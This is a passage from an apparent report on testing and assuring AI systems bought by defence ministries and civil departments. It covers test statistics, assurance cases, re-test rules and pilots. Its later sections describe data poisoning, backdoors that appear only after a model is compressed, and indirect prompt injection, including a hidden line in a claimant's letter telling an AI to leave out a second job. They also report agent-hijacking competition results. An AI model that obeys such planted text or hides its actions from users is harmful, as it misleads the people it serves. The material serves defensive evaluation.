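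Other targets are out of reach because typical models err too often. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, compare typical machine learning models with the most demanding level of an industrial safety standard, which allows between one failure in 10,000 uses and one in 100,000. They put the error rate of models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000. Newer models may do better on some tasks, but even the easier end of the standard's range requires 30,000 trials without a failure, and a model that errs once in 1,000 times would average about 30 errors in that many trials. When the stakes are that high, the buyer needs a safeguard that still works when the model is wrong.

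### Why field data break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions of use, and that nobody changes the system during the test. Field data often violate the first two assumptions.

Each flight produces many aerial images with the same light, the same ground and often the same vehicles. Suppose testers collect 3,000 images on ten flights and the aid makes no mistakes. If the images were independent, this would support a failure rate below 0.1%. If the aid's success depends entirely on the conditions of each flight, so that it handles either all of a flight's images or none, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, which support a failure rate below 26%. The limit supported by the test will lie somewhere between these figures, and another 20 flights would narrow the gap much more than another 3,000 images from the same ten.

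The second assumption fails when testers use whatever images they can get. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, describes testing under "operationally-representative conditions". But the European Defence Agency says developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets. For the vehicle aid, these might show the army's own vehicles on its own training area in good flying weather. However many such images testers use, they cannot learn from them how the aid performs on another army's vehicles in a ploughed field in November.

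Testers with enough images of each kind can correct for a poor mix by measuring the aid separately in each set of conditions and weighting the results by the expected proportions. However, the number of trials grows quickly. Three kinds of terrain, three levels of cloud and four ranges give 36 combinations, and 299 trials for each come to 10,764. Even the good aid that fails once in 1,000 images would make about 11 mistakes in that many trials, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one combination. The buyer has to allow some failures, merge combinations that behave alike, or accept a narrower ODD.

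Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. The US guidebook warns that machine learning errors often don't follow a bell curve. Extreme errors are not unusual, particularly on inputs far from the centre of the data, and a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Testers should therefore examine each failure as well as count them. For example, mistaking one school bus for a missile launcher in perfect light is more worrying than missing three lorries in fog.

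Some of these gaps will close only once people use the system in its real setting. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers such operational testing separately.

### What "95% accurate" allows

Suppose the ministry now asks for a version of the aid that marks hostile vehicles, and requires it to be "95% accurate". The supplier delivers an aid that marks 95% of hostile vehicles (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of other vehicles unmarked (its specificity). In one month the aid examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them hostile.

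| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alert | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Aid raises no alert | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The aid classifies 9,500 vehicles correctly, so it is 95% accurate and the supplier has met the requirement. But only 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16%, are right, so an analyst would be mistaken to take "95% accurate" to mean that an alert is 95% likely to be right.

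The false alerts outnumber the true ones because there are 99 other vehicles for every hostile one, so even a small rate of false alerts produces many of them. The proportion of hostile vehicles is called the base rate. If one vehicle in ten were hostile, the same aid's alerts would be right about 68% of the time. If one in 1,000 were, the figure would be about 2%.

Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The US guidebook recommends considering both, and cautions against merging them into a single score such as F1, their harmonic mean. An aid with 90% precision and 50% recall has the same F1 (0.64) as one with 50% precision and 90% recall, but the first misses half of the hostile vehicles and the second misses a tenth.

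Test sets often over-represent rare classes, which makes the problem easy to overlook. JSP 936 notes that rare classes may need over-representation in the data so that the model learns to classify them properly. If the verification set contains 1,000 hostile vehicles and 1,000 others, the aid raises 950 true alerts and 50 false ones, and its precision is 95%. The set still measures sensitivity and specificity correctly, but precision has to be recalculated for the base rate in service, and the supplier's brochure may well not give the recalculated figure.

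A better requirement would derive its thresholds for sensitivity and specificity, which the supplier can influence, from the precision that analysts need at the expected base rate. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 vehicles are hostile and the aid detects 95 of them. For at least half of its alerts to be right, it may raise no more than 95 false alerts among the other 9,900 vehicles, which requires a specificity of just over 99%. For 90% of alerts to be right, it may raise only about ten false alerts, or roughly one per 1,000 non-hostile vehicles. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with non-hostile vehicles without a false alert.

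The same calculation applies to the benefit model. About 5,000 of the 100,000 claims contain an error, and the 2,000 investigations find 600 of them. Precision is 30% and recall is 12%, so 88% of the claims with errors go unexamined. Even a perfect model could find only 40% of the claims with errors in 2,000 investigations. A model that selected no claims would be 95% accurate while finding no errors. The British civil framework lists precision and recall among its metrics, but one of its sample results is a validation accuracy of 92% against a target of 90%.

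### At least as good as what it replaces

JSP 936 allows, but does not require, projects to use the "Globally At Least Equivalent" test if their old performance targets remain acceptable. The directive also allows a project to argue that the AI's specific risk is no greater than that of the system or people it replaces. This is a reasonable standard, because requiring perfection could exclude an aid that makes fewer mistakes than the analysts do.

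The buyer then has to know how good the analysts are. *AI in Defence*, a blog post by Mind Foundry, which sells AI for defence, points out that people's performance is much harder to measure than a model's and may be well below 100%. Analysts who know they are being tested will probably look harder than they do at the end of a night shift. If the ministry compares the aid with those test results, it may reject an aid that would have been an improvement.

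Showing that the aid performs as well as analysts also takes a lot of data. Suppose analysts find 94% of vehicles, and the ministry wants to show with 95% confidence that the aid's detection rate is no more than two percentage points lower. If the two are equally good and the ministry wants an 80% chance that the test will succeed, the aid and the analysts must each be tested on about 1,750 vehicles, using separate sets of images. Testing both on the same images usually reduces the number.

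The word "globally" also allows the aid to be worse at something important. Suppose 80 of every 100 vehicles are tanks and 20 are fuel lorries. Analysts find 92% of the tanks and 90% of the lorries, or 91.6% overall. The aid finds 98% of the tanks and 70% of the lorries, or 92.4% overall. The aid passes, but a commander planning to cut off the enemy's fuel would be worse off with it. The buyer can prevent this by setting a minimum detection rate for each type of vehicle.

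Equal scores also don't show whether errors are shared. Analysts have different blind spots, so a colleague may spot what one of them misses, but all copies of the same model make the same mistake on the same image.

### Joining the results into an assurance case

Once the ministry has its test results, somebody has to explain why they justify using the aid. An assurance case is a written argument that does this. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. In the paper's framework for the US defence department, the main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life, while it operates "within its defined scope".

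The author of the case breaks the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, and states what each step assumes. Part of the case for the vehicle aid might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The aid finds at least 90% of listed vehicles | It found 920 of 1,000 in the verification images | The images match the mix of terrain and cover in service |
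| It rarely raises flags outside its ODD | It raised none on 299 such images | The 299 images are independent and typical of what it will meet |
| Analysts can handle the false flags | They kept up with five per 100 images in a timed trial | They will receive no more images per hour than in the trial |
| The ministry is using the model it tested | The installed files match the tested ones | Nobody has changed the camera or its software |

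Adler and Klaes argue that an assurance case suits AI better than a standard with a fixed list of safety measures. Such a standard leaves implicit why the measures add up to a safe system, and that reasoning may no longer hold when the system is more complex than the standard's writers expected. An assurance case makes the reasoning explicit, so an auditor can challenge it. Their approach also lets a manufacturer build on its suppliers' cases if it meets the assumptions in each one.

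A case can fail because its author overlooked an assumption. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The argument assumes that the camera can pick up a worker's body heat, but thick clothing might prevent that. Similarly, every tank in the vehicle aid's verification images might be standing in churned mud. If the model has learned to rely on the mud, it will miss tanks on tarmac, and the risk owner could not tell this from the table above. Unknown edge cases cause the same problem, because nobody can list an assumption about a situation they haven't imagined.

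Specialists who each check only their own part of a system can also miss failures. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks an application for familiar weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither has considered whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously. To address this, the Defence AI Centre's 2026 handbook for practitioners calls for a "system card" in addition to the card for each model. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, concludes that suppliers will need evidence about the whole system as well as model scores.

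Small doubts also add up. If the main claim depends on five supporting claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. A case with 95% confidence in every part may therefore justify only 75% confidence in the main claim.

Perhaps the greatest danger is that the people who write the case usually want approval. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* recommends trying to make the system misbehave, and suggests that testers who find no negative evidence probably haven't looked hard enough. This is compatible with demanding 299 trials without a failure, because the two kinds of test have different purposes. Random trials estimate how often the aid fails in ordinary use, while a deliberate search shows how it fails. Because testers choose the hardest cases for the search, they can't use its results to estimate the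 failure rate. The case for the aid should report both kinds of test, including the tank on tarmac that the aid missed.

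## Evaluation in the place of use and after each model change

The assurance case for the vehicle aid depended on images in service resembling the test images, analysts being no busier than in the timed trial, and nobody changing the equipment. Even if all three conditions hold when the risk owner signs, they may no longer hold three months later.

Suppose an army uses an AI aid to find vehicles in images, then starts compressing the images to send them over a weaker radio link. A person barely notices the difference, but the aid loses the fine edges it relies on, and its detection rate falls from 92% to 81%. The analysts in the trial had a week's training, but their replacements get ten minutes from a colleague. A poor network can also reduce the number of vehicles found, even if the model works as well as before. If the aid runs on a distant server and 30% of requests time out, a 92% detection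 rate on processed images becomes 64% overall, unless analysts search the remaining images themselves. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends revising metrics as testing goes on, because technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance".

General-purpose language models make the problem worse. The aid does one job, but an analyst can ask a language model to translate a radio message, summarise a report or write a computer program. The buyer can't list every task in advance, so any test covers only a sample. The models also change often. In August 2026 the Pentagon added two models to GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It was also preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).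 The reason was the contract dispute, not a test result, but much of what staff had learned about Claude's typical mistakes would no longer help them.

### Five ways to collect evidence

| Method | What people do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give models a fixed set of tasks and score the answers | Which model does best on those tasks | Whether the tasks resemble the real work |
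| Developmental test | Engineers test the system while they can still change it | Where it fails, and often why | How ordinary users will cope with it |
| Operational test | Typical users carry out realistic missions with it | Whether the unit does its job better | Rare failures and the effect of later changes |
| Pilot | A limited group uses it for real work for a limited time | Its effect on real cases and workloads | Its effect in other places, or once the novelty fades |
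| Monitoring | Staff track inputs, outputs and corrections throughout its use | That something has changed | Often, what has changed |

An operational test and a pilot can look alike because both put the system in front of its real users. But in an operational test of the aid, the testers have parked the vehicles themselves and can tell which ones it missed, whereas in a pilot the vehicles belong to somebody else and the army may never find out.

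Monitoring has the same weakness. About 16% of the alerts from the hostile-vehicle version of the aid were right. If the enemy withdraws half of its vehicles, that figure drops to about 9%, although the aid works exactly as before. Conversely, if an update makes the aid more cautious, a larger share of its alerts may be right while it misses more vehicles, and anyone watching only the alerts would see an improvement. Somebody therefore has to search a random sample of the unflagged images for missed vehicles every week.

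A buyer can't monitor everything itself, because some problems are visible only to the supplier. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that two US senators, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed in October 2026 to address this. Companies with defence AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report thefts of a model and similar security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the issue is material. Every 90 days they would also have to certify that the information they had already given was still accurate. The company would decide when an issue is material, so a slow internal investigation could delay the report for months.

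### The evaluation harness called Mystic Depot

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a common way of testing AI for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the project, called Mystic Depot. DIU asked for benchmarks based on government work and for an evaluation harness, software that gives a model the tasks, then scores and reports the results. The harness had to work with any supplier's model, including on classified networks with no outside connection.

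The benchmarks would start from a mission. According to ExecutiveGov, suppliers had to identify the capabilities that matter for the mission, break them into measurable tasks and define how to score each one. For the analyst, "report what moved at the depot overnight" might become four tasks: find the vehicles, match them to the previous day's, count the differences, and write a summary that states only what the evidence supports. If a model did the first three well but invented a convoy in the summary, a single score for "image intelligence" might not reveal the error.

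DIU also wanted to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. In test results from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, and human analysts 84%, according to War on the Rocks. Those figures don't measure how well analysts would do with Maven's help. If the analysts always deferred to Maven, the team would score 60%. If their errors were unrelated to Maven's and the team always recognised the right answer when either had it, the team would be wrong only when both were, which is 16% of 40%, or 6.4% of the time, and would score about 94%. Real teams could fall anywhere in this range, depending largely on how often people notice the machine's errors, so their accuracy can only be found by testing them together.

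The harness was also supposed to run automated attacks on the model and to simulate "operational stress and network degradation" in a way that testers could repeat. Repeatability matters because testers can't compare two models' scores if one model loses its connection for ten minutes and the other for an hour.

DIU's term "gaming resistance" refers to the familiar problem that suppliers can train on benchmarks. Suppose a model would solve 70% of fresh questions, but 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions have leaked and it has learned the answers to all of them. It scores 82 (40 plus 70% of the other 60) and beats a model that solves 78% of the questions without having seen any of them. Keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly both help. NIST, the US standards institute, took a similar approach with a platform announced in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data in selected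 areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). DIU also required that the evaluation give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", as quoted by Michael Peck of Defense News.

Companies had until 24 March to respond. There has been no public sign of an award or a working harness since then. The Defense Innovation Unit describes this kind of notice as a problem statement, broader than a traditional solicitation, so publishing one doesn't commit the unit to buying anything. The unit could have made an award without announcing it, but War on the Rocks wrote after June that the department still had no independent benchmarking infrastructure and relied on its vendors' benchmarks.

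A harness would also not oblige anyone to act on a bad score. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the department for lacking benchmarks that are both standardised and enforceable. Mystic Depot might supply the standard tasks, but someone would still have to set a pass mark and reject the models that fall below it.

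### The operational testing rules and the office behind them

US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether typical military users can use the equipment effectively. A major weapons programme must complete one before full production, and simulation alone doesn't count. Even a finished Mystic Depot could not replace this test for a major weapon. The requirement probably doesn't apply to a subscription to a commercial language model, because that is not a major weapons programme.

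More detailed rules from the US Department of Defense took effect on 9 December 2024. *DOD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy for operational testing and for live-fire testing, which examines how weapons and their crews withstand attack. Manual 5000.101, issued the same day, sets out procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The board created by Hegseth's January 2026 strategy can waive any part of these rules that no statute requires.

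Both documents come from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office. In May 2025, after they were published, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The order cut the office's staff of 94 by about half and its authorised civilian posts by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

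GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects. The office oversaw 173 programmes in the 2025 financial year, down from 265 in 2024 and the first total below 237 in several years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of that fall is harmless, since programmes leave the list when they finish testing, merge or end. The middle tier, a fast acquisition route, is more of a concern. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of its roughly 110 active efforts, and the office's staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational tests.

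GAO found a greater chance that weapons with undocumented faults will reach troops, but it did not confirm a case of this. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because the people who would normally have documented the faults lost their jobs.

The office has removed its public reports from its website, and readers now need a defence department access card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that two Democratic members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses. This is a plausible worry about detailed findings, but it hardly justifies hiding the whole collection, and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports.

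### Thirty days from release to use

Planning an operational test with a real unit can easily take longer than the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows between a model's public release and its use. According to War on the Rocks, the June presidential memorandum also gave the department a month.

Delaying a better model does harm, which advocates of testing sometimes overlook. Suppose a headquarters produces 10,000 summaries a month with a language model, and 10% of them contain a serious error. A new model would reduce this to 6%. If testers take three months to approve it, the headquarters issues 1,200 faulty summaries that the new model would have prevented. Suppliers also release new models every few months, so testers who took six months would often approve a model that already had a successor. Hegseth made the general argument in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk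 in order to decrease operational risk". He would accept more failed purchases if troops got better equipment sooner. War on the Rocks opposes the 30-day deadline, but even it says that the department needed to clear many of the old obstacles. Certifying that one system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months.

However, the 1,200 errors are avoidable only if the new model is better at this headquarters' summaries, which nobody knows until it has been tested. A model can improve on average and still get worse at one job, or respond badly to instructions that staff wrote for its predecessor. War on the Rocks also argues that rushing is self-defeating, because operators stop using a tool once it has surprised them a few times. This is convincing for a chatbot that people can ignore, but the argument offers less protection where the software ranks targets, since an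 analyst under pressure may have no other list to work from.

The two sides disagree much less when they consider particular tasks. A team could compare the old and new models in a few days if it had a harness and a store of past cases ready before the release. Staff could then draft letters with the new model on day 30, while the old one continued to rank targets until a unit had tried the replacement in an exercise. GAO found something similar when it compared the department's policies with the practice of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly and seek users' views throughout. MeriTalk reports that the department's policies for software and urgent purchases include some of this, but that the policies for its most expensive programmes include very little. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

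All this depends on preparation that the department has mostly not done. The June memorandum ordered standard testing methods but provided no money for them, and the office developing clearer test procedures lost staff in the spring. The 30 days start when a company releases its model, even if no one is ready to test it.

### A re-test rule for the vehicle aid

The British framework for civil departments, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, recommends re-testing a model whenever it changes, including after new data, a new release or a modification to the surrounding software. A contract needs to be more specific. The ministry's rule for the vehicle aid and its attached language model might begin like this:

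| What has changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The detection model, including any retraining | Every test in the assurance case, and every failure recorded so far |
| The language model, its standing instructions or its settings | Every approved task, several times each, because answers vary |
| The camera or the image compression | The detection tests, on new images from the changed equipment |
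| The screen that analysts see | The timed trial with analysts |
| The place, the season or the users | A sample from the new conditions, then a short pilot |
| Nothing that the supplier has announced | A fixed set of 200 cases every week, to catch silent changes |

The weekly check matters most for a model that runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier can replace it without the ministry noticing.

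The rule also has to define a regression, meaning a result on which the update does worse than the version in service by more than an agreed margin. Suppose the margin is three percentage points for each listed type of vehicle. The supplier delivers version 5, and the test team runs versions 4 and 5 on the same 1,000 vehicles:

| | Version 4 finds | Version 5 finds | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
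| 200 fuel lorries | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) | 2 | 22 |
| 800 other vehicles | 740 (92.5%) | 780 (97.5%) | 48 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 940 (94%) | 50 | 30 |

The supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement from 92% to 94%, but version 5 is ten points worse on fuel lorries, which is a regression under the rule. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The versions disagree about 24 of the lorries, and if they were equally good, each would be right about half the time in those cases. A split as uneven as the observed 22 to 2 would then occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

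Smaller differences between versions need more care because they can arise by chance. Suppose the team compares the versions in 36 combinations of terrain, cloud and range, and counts a drop in performance as a regression if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. An update that performs exactly as well as the previous version will then produce about two false alarms on average. The team should therefore repeat any suspicious result on fresh images before reporting it. It should also replace some of the verification images after each update, since a supplier that learns which images its model failed on can train the next version to pass them. The ministry may also want a short list of errors that no improvement elsewhere can offset, such as marking an ambulance as a military vehicle.

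The supplier declares what it has changed, and an independent team runs the tests. The head of imagery analysis, who accepted the original results, can then refuse version 5, accept the loss in writing, or install it and remove fuel lorries from the operational design domain. The last option is sensible only if somebody else is looking for fuel lorries. For an urgent security fix, the rule could let her install the update immediately for a narrower set of uses, provided the team completes the tests within two weeks.

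All these options require version 4 to be available. The contract should require the supplier to keep it available until the ministry has accepted its replacement. If a buyer has to drop a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, it should run both models on the same cases before it switches the old one off, because afterwards it can compare the new model only with the results it saved.

A re-test rule for the benefit model should also cover the rate of needless investigations in each group of claimants. A correction for one group can disadvantage another, and this may appear only when the model is used on live cases.

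### Two pilots in civil government

The city of Amsterdam had this experience with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun described the project in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city designed the model with the childcare benefits scandal in mind. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each fact contributes to the score.

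Even without those characteristics, the model wrongly flagged men and applicants with a migration background more often in the developers' tests on past cases. The developers then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others, and the gaps largely disappeared on the historical data.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on live applications for about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding those who deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project later that year.

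The reversal probably has something to do with the data, which covered only people the city had already investigated, because nobody knows whether the others made mistakes. The investigated group may differ from the people who apply in a given spring. Some critics concluded that no city should score welfare applicants at all. A narrower conclusion is that the bias tests before the pilot were worth doing but could not predict its results. The comparison with caseworkers was just as important, because even a perfectly fair model would have subjected more people to needless investigation if it was no better than the existing staff.

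A more ordinary pilot shows how much the choice of measure matters. The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave its staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, from October to December 2024, and published its evaluation in August 2025. 72% of users were satisfied. The evaluators also observed some staff doing set tasks with and without the assistant. With it, people summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no evidence that the assistant had made the department more productive.

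The Government Digital Service ran a much larger trial of the same product in the same months, with 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Some of the difference may be real, because departments do different work. But people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken, and time saved on a slide deck is lost if a colleague has to correct it. A department considering such a tool for benefit investigators should time them on real files and have someone else check the results.

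## Robustness under disruption and deliberate manipulation

Pilots and weekly re-tests measure how a system handles the cases that happen to arrive. They reveal much less about what happens when a server fails on a busy night, or when an opponent chooses the inputs in order to make the system fail. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four properties that matter here, and the vehicle aid could fail on each of them separately:

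- Reliability: over a month of clear mornings, the aid misses 15% of the listed vehicles, although the contract allows it to miss only 10%.
- Robustness: smoke from a burning field drifts across the image, and the aid draws boxes around patches of smoke instead of displaying a warning.
- Security: an employee of a subcontractor changes the labels on some training images, so the aid learns to ignore lorries with a particular marking.
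- Resilience: the server restarts after a power cut, but the aid has lost the 400 images that were waiting, and nobody notices.

Reliability, robustness, security and resilience each need their own kind of test, so a good result on one is no evidence about the others. Testers measure reliability with typical images from inside the operational design domain (ODD), and robustness with images from outside it. To test security, they need someone to play the attacker. To test resilience, they can cut the power, time the recovery and check that the aid lists every image it failed to process.

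A lorry that an enemy has painted to fool the aid belongs to both categories. It is a question of robustness because it is an input outside the intended design, but under the directive, staff must also cover misleading inputs in their security analysis. Unlike smoke, an enemy can respond to an improved aid by trying another pattern, and this difference matters more than the label.

### How an adversary can affect a learned system

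*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, corrupt its outputs, extract private information from it or misuse it. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and deliberately does not recommend how much risk to accept.

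The most direct way to manipulate a system is to alter its input. Researchers have made image classifiers label a stop sign as a speed limit sign by changing the stop sign's appearance. A military opponent might try to use a pattern to hide a lorry from the system, even though a human analyst would recognise the lorry immediately.

An attacker with access to the training data can do damage that ordinary tests won't find. None of the ministry's 1,000 verification vehicles carries the marking that the subcontractor's employee chose, so the aid still finds 920 of them and passes, but in service it finds none of the marked lorries. More random testing wouldn't help, because only the attacker knows what to look for. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that planted behaviour can survive later safety training, and theoretical work on versions that would be impossible to detect. TrojAI, a US research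 programme in which NIST takes part, is developing ways to find such behaviour. For now, the buyer's best protection is probably the record of where the data came from, which the British directive already requires.

Planted behaviour can also arrive inside a component from another company, and nobody can read a model's numbers for faults the way a programmer reads source code. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a small computer such as one aboard a drone. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker can prepare a language model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once compressed. Testers should therefore test the compressed version that the drone will carry.

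An attacker may not need access to the supplier to manipulate a language model. The model receives its user's instructions and the documents it works on as a single stream of text, with no reliable separation between them, so anyone who writes one of the documents can include text that the model treats as an instruction. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking if the model can also take actions. For example, if the benefits department uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters for its investigators, a letter might contain a hidden line telling any AI to leave the claimant's second job out of the summary.

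### From controlled tests to the battlefield

Research on attacks against image recognition has mostly taken place in controlled conditions. DARPA's earlier programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), supported work on general defences and produced public tools for testing them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* introduces a newer programme with a more practical aim. It acknowledges that researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of poisoned data, deceptive patches and stolen models, but notes that they typically did so in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. The security risks to systems in the field therefore "remain largely unknown".

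SABER is meant to create a red team for military AI, which would attack systems on their owner's behalf. Its targets are autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to the March 2025 notice reposted by GovernmentContracts.us. DARPA told bidders that the programme would include exercises with uncrewed vehicles. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks. For example, an enemy might jam the radio link to degrade the images the AI system receives, and a crude pattern could then be enough to hide a lorry.

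Real enemies seem likely to use netting and wooden decoys, at least at first, because these need no knowledge of machine learning. That is a good reason to test simple deceptions before sophisticated ones, though the sophisticated ones may still appear later.

### What an attack success rate measures

A supplier's claim that attacks succeed only 1% of the time means little until the supplier describes the attacker. The description should state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how many attempts he gets. One attacker of the benefits department might be a claimant who uploads a single document and never sees the summary. Another might be a gang that rents the same commercial model and practises on it for a month. The system might stop nearly every attempt by the claimant but very few by the gang.

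Repeated attacks can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% over 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99% over 500. To keep the chance of any success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about one in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take more than 58,000 failed test attacks in a row, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones that real opponents will invent.

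Real attempts to hijack an AI agent are rarely independent. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests in which staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to hijack agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded on every task, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others. Repeating a failed attack can therefore achieve less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. An attacker who learns from each failure or shares a working text with other people can achieve more.

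The five tasks also differed in seriousness. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A low success rate for the second might be more worrying than a higher one for the first, so a contract should set a threshold for each kind of harm as well as for the average.

### Attacks that respond to the defence

In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack in response. In one such test, CAISI staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on one random set of tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for.

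A fixed set of test attacks becomes outdated because suppliers learn to block those attacks while attackers invent others. *AutoPI* (2026) describes testing against such a set as measuring robustness to a "frozen distribution". Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences whose reported attack success rate was zero. An old set can still show whether an update has made a system vulnerable to attacks it used to block, but it can't show that the system would withstand new ones.

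Even an adaptive test can make a defence look better than it is if the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes a test of an automated attacker against the researchers' own defence, in which the attacker's software made no measurable progress in most configurations. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness and limited their claims to fixed attacks. Few suppliers are likely to be so careful, but a buyer can ask them to run the same attacker against the undefended model. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defended model provides no information about the defence.

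Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human red-teaming might be nearing its limit, especially on the company's Gemini models. Their automated attacker could still reliably make models, including some that had looked robust in public tests, follow instructions hidden in the data they read.

Kurakin and colleagues used random harmless actions as the attacker's goals. A model might refuse to leak a password because it has learned that leaks are dangerous, yet follow an instruction in a document to rename a file. Renaming the file does no damage, but it shows that the model has failed to distinguish its user's instructions from the text it reads.

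### Two competitions to hijack agents

The largest measurements come from two public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan AI, with support from AI laboratories and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks, most models broke a rule in nearly every job within 10 to 100 attempts.

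In the later competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. If the attack succeeds, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

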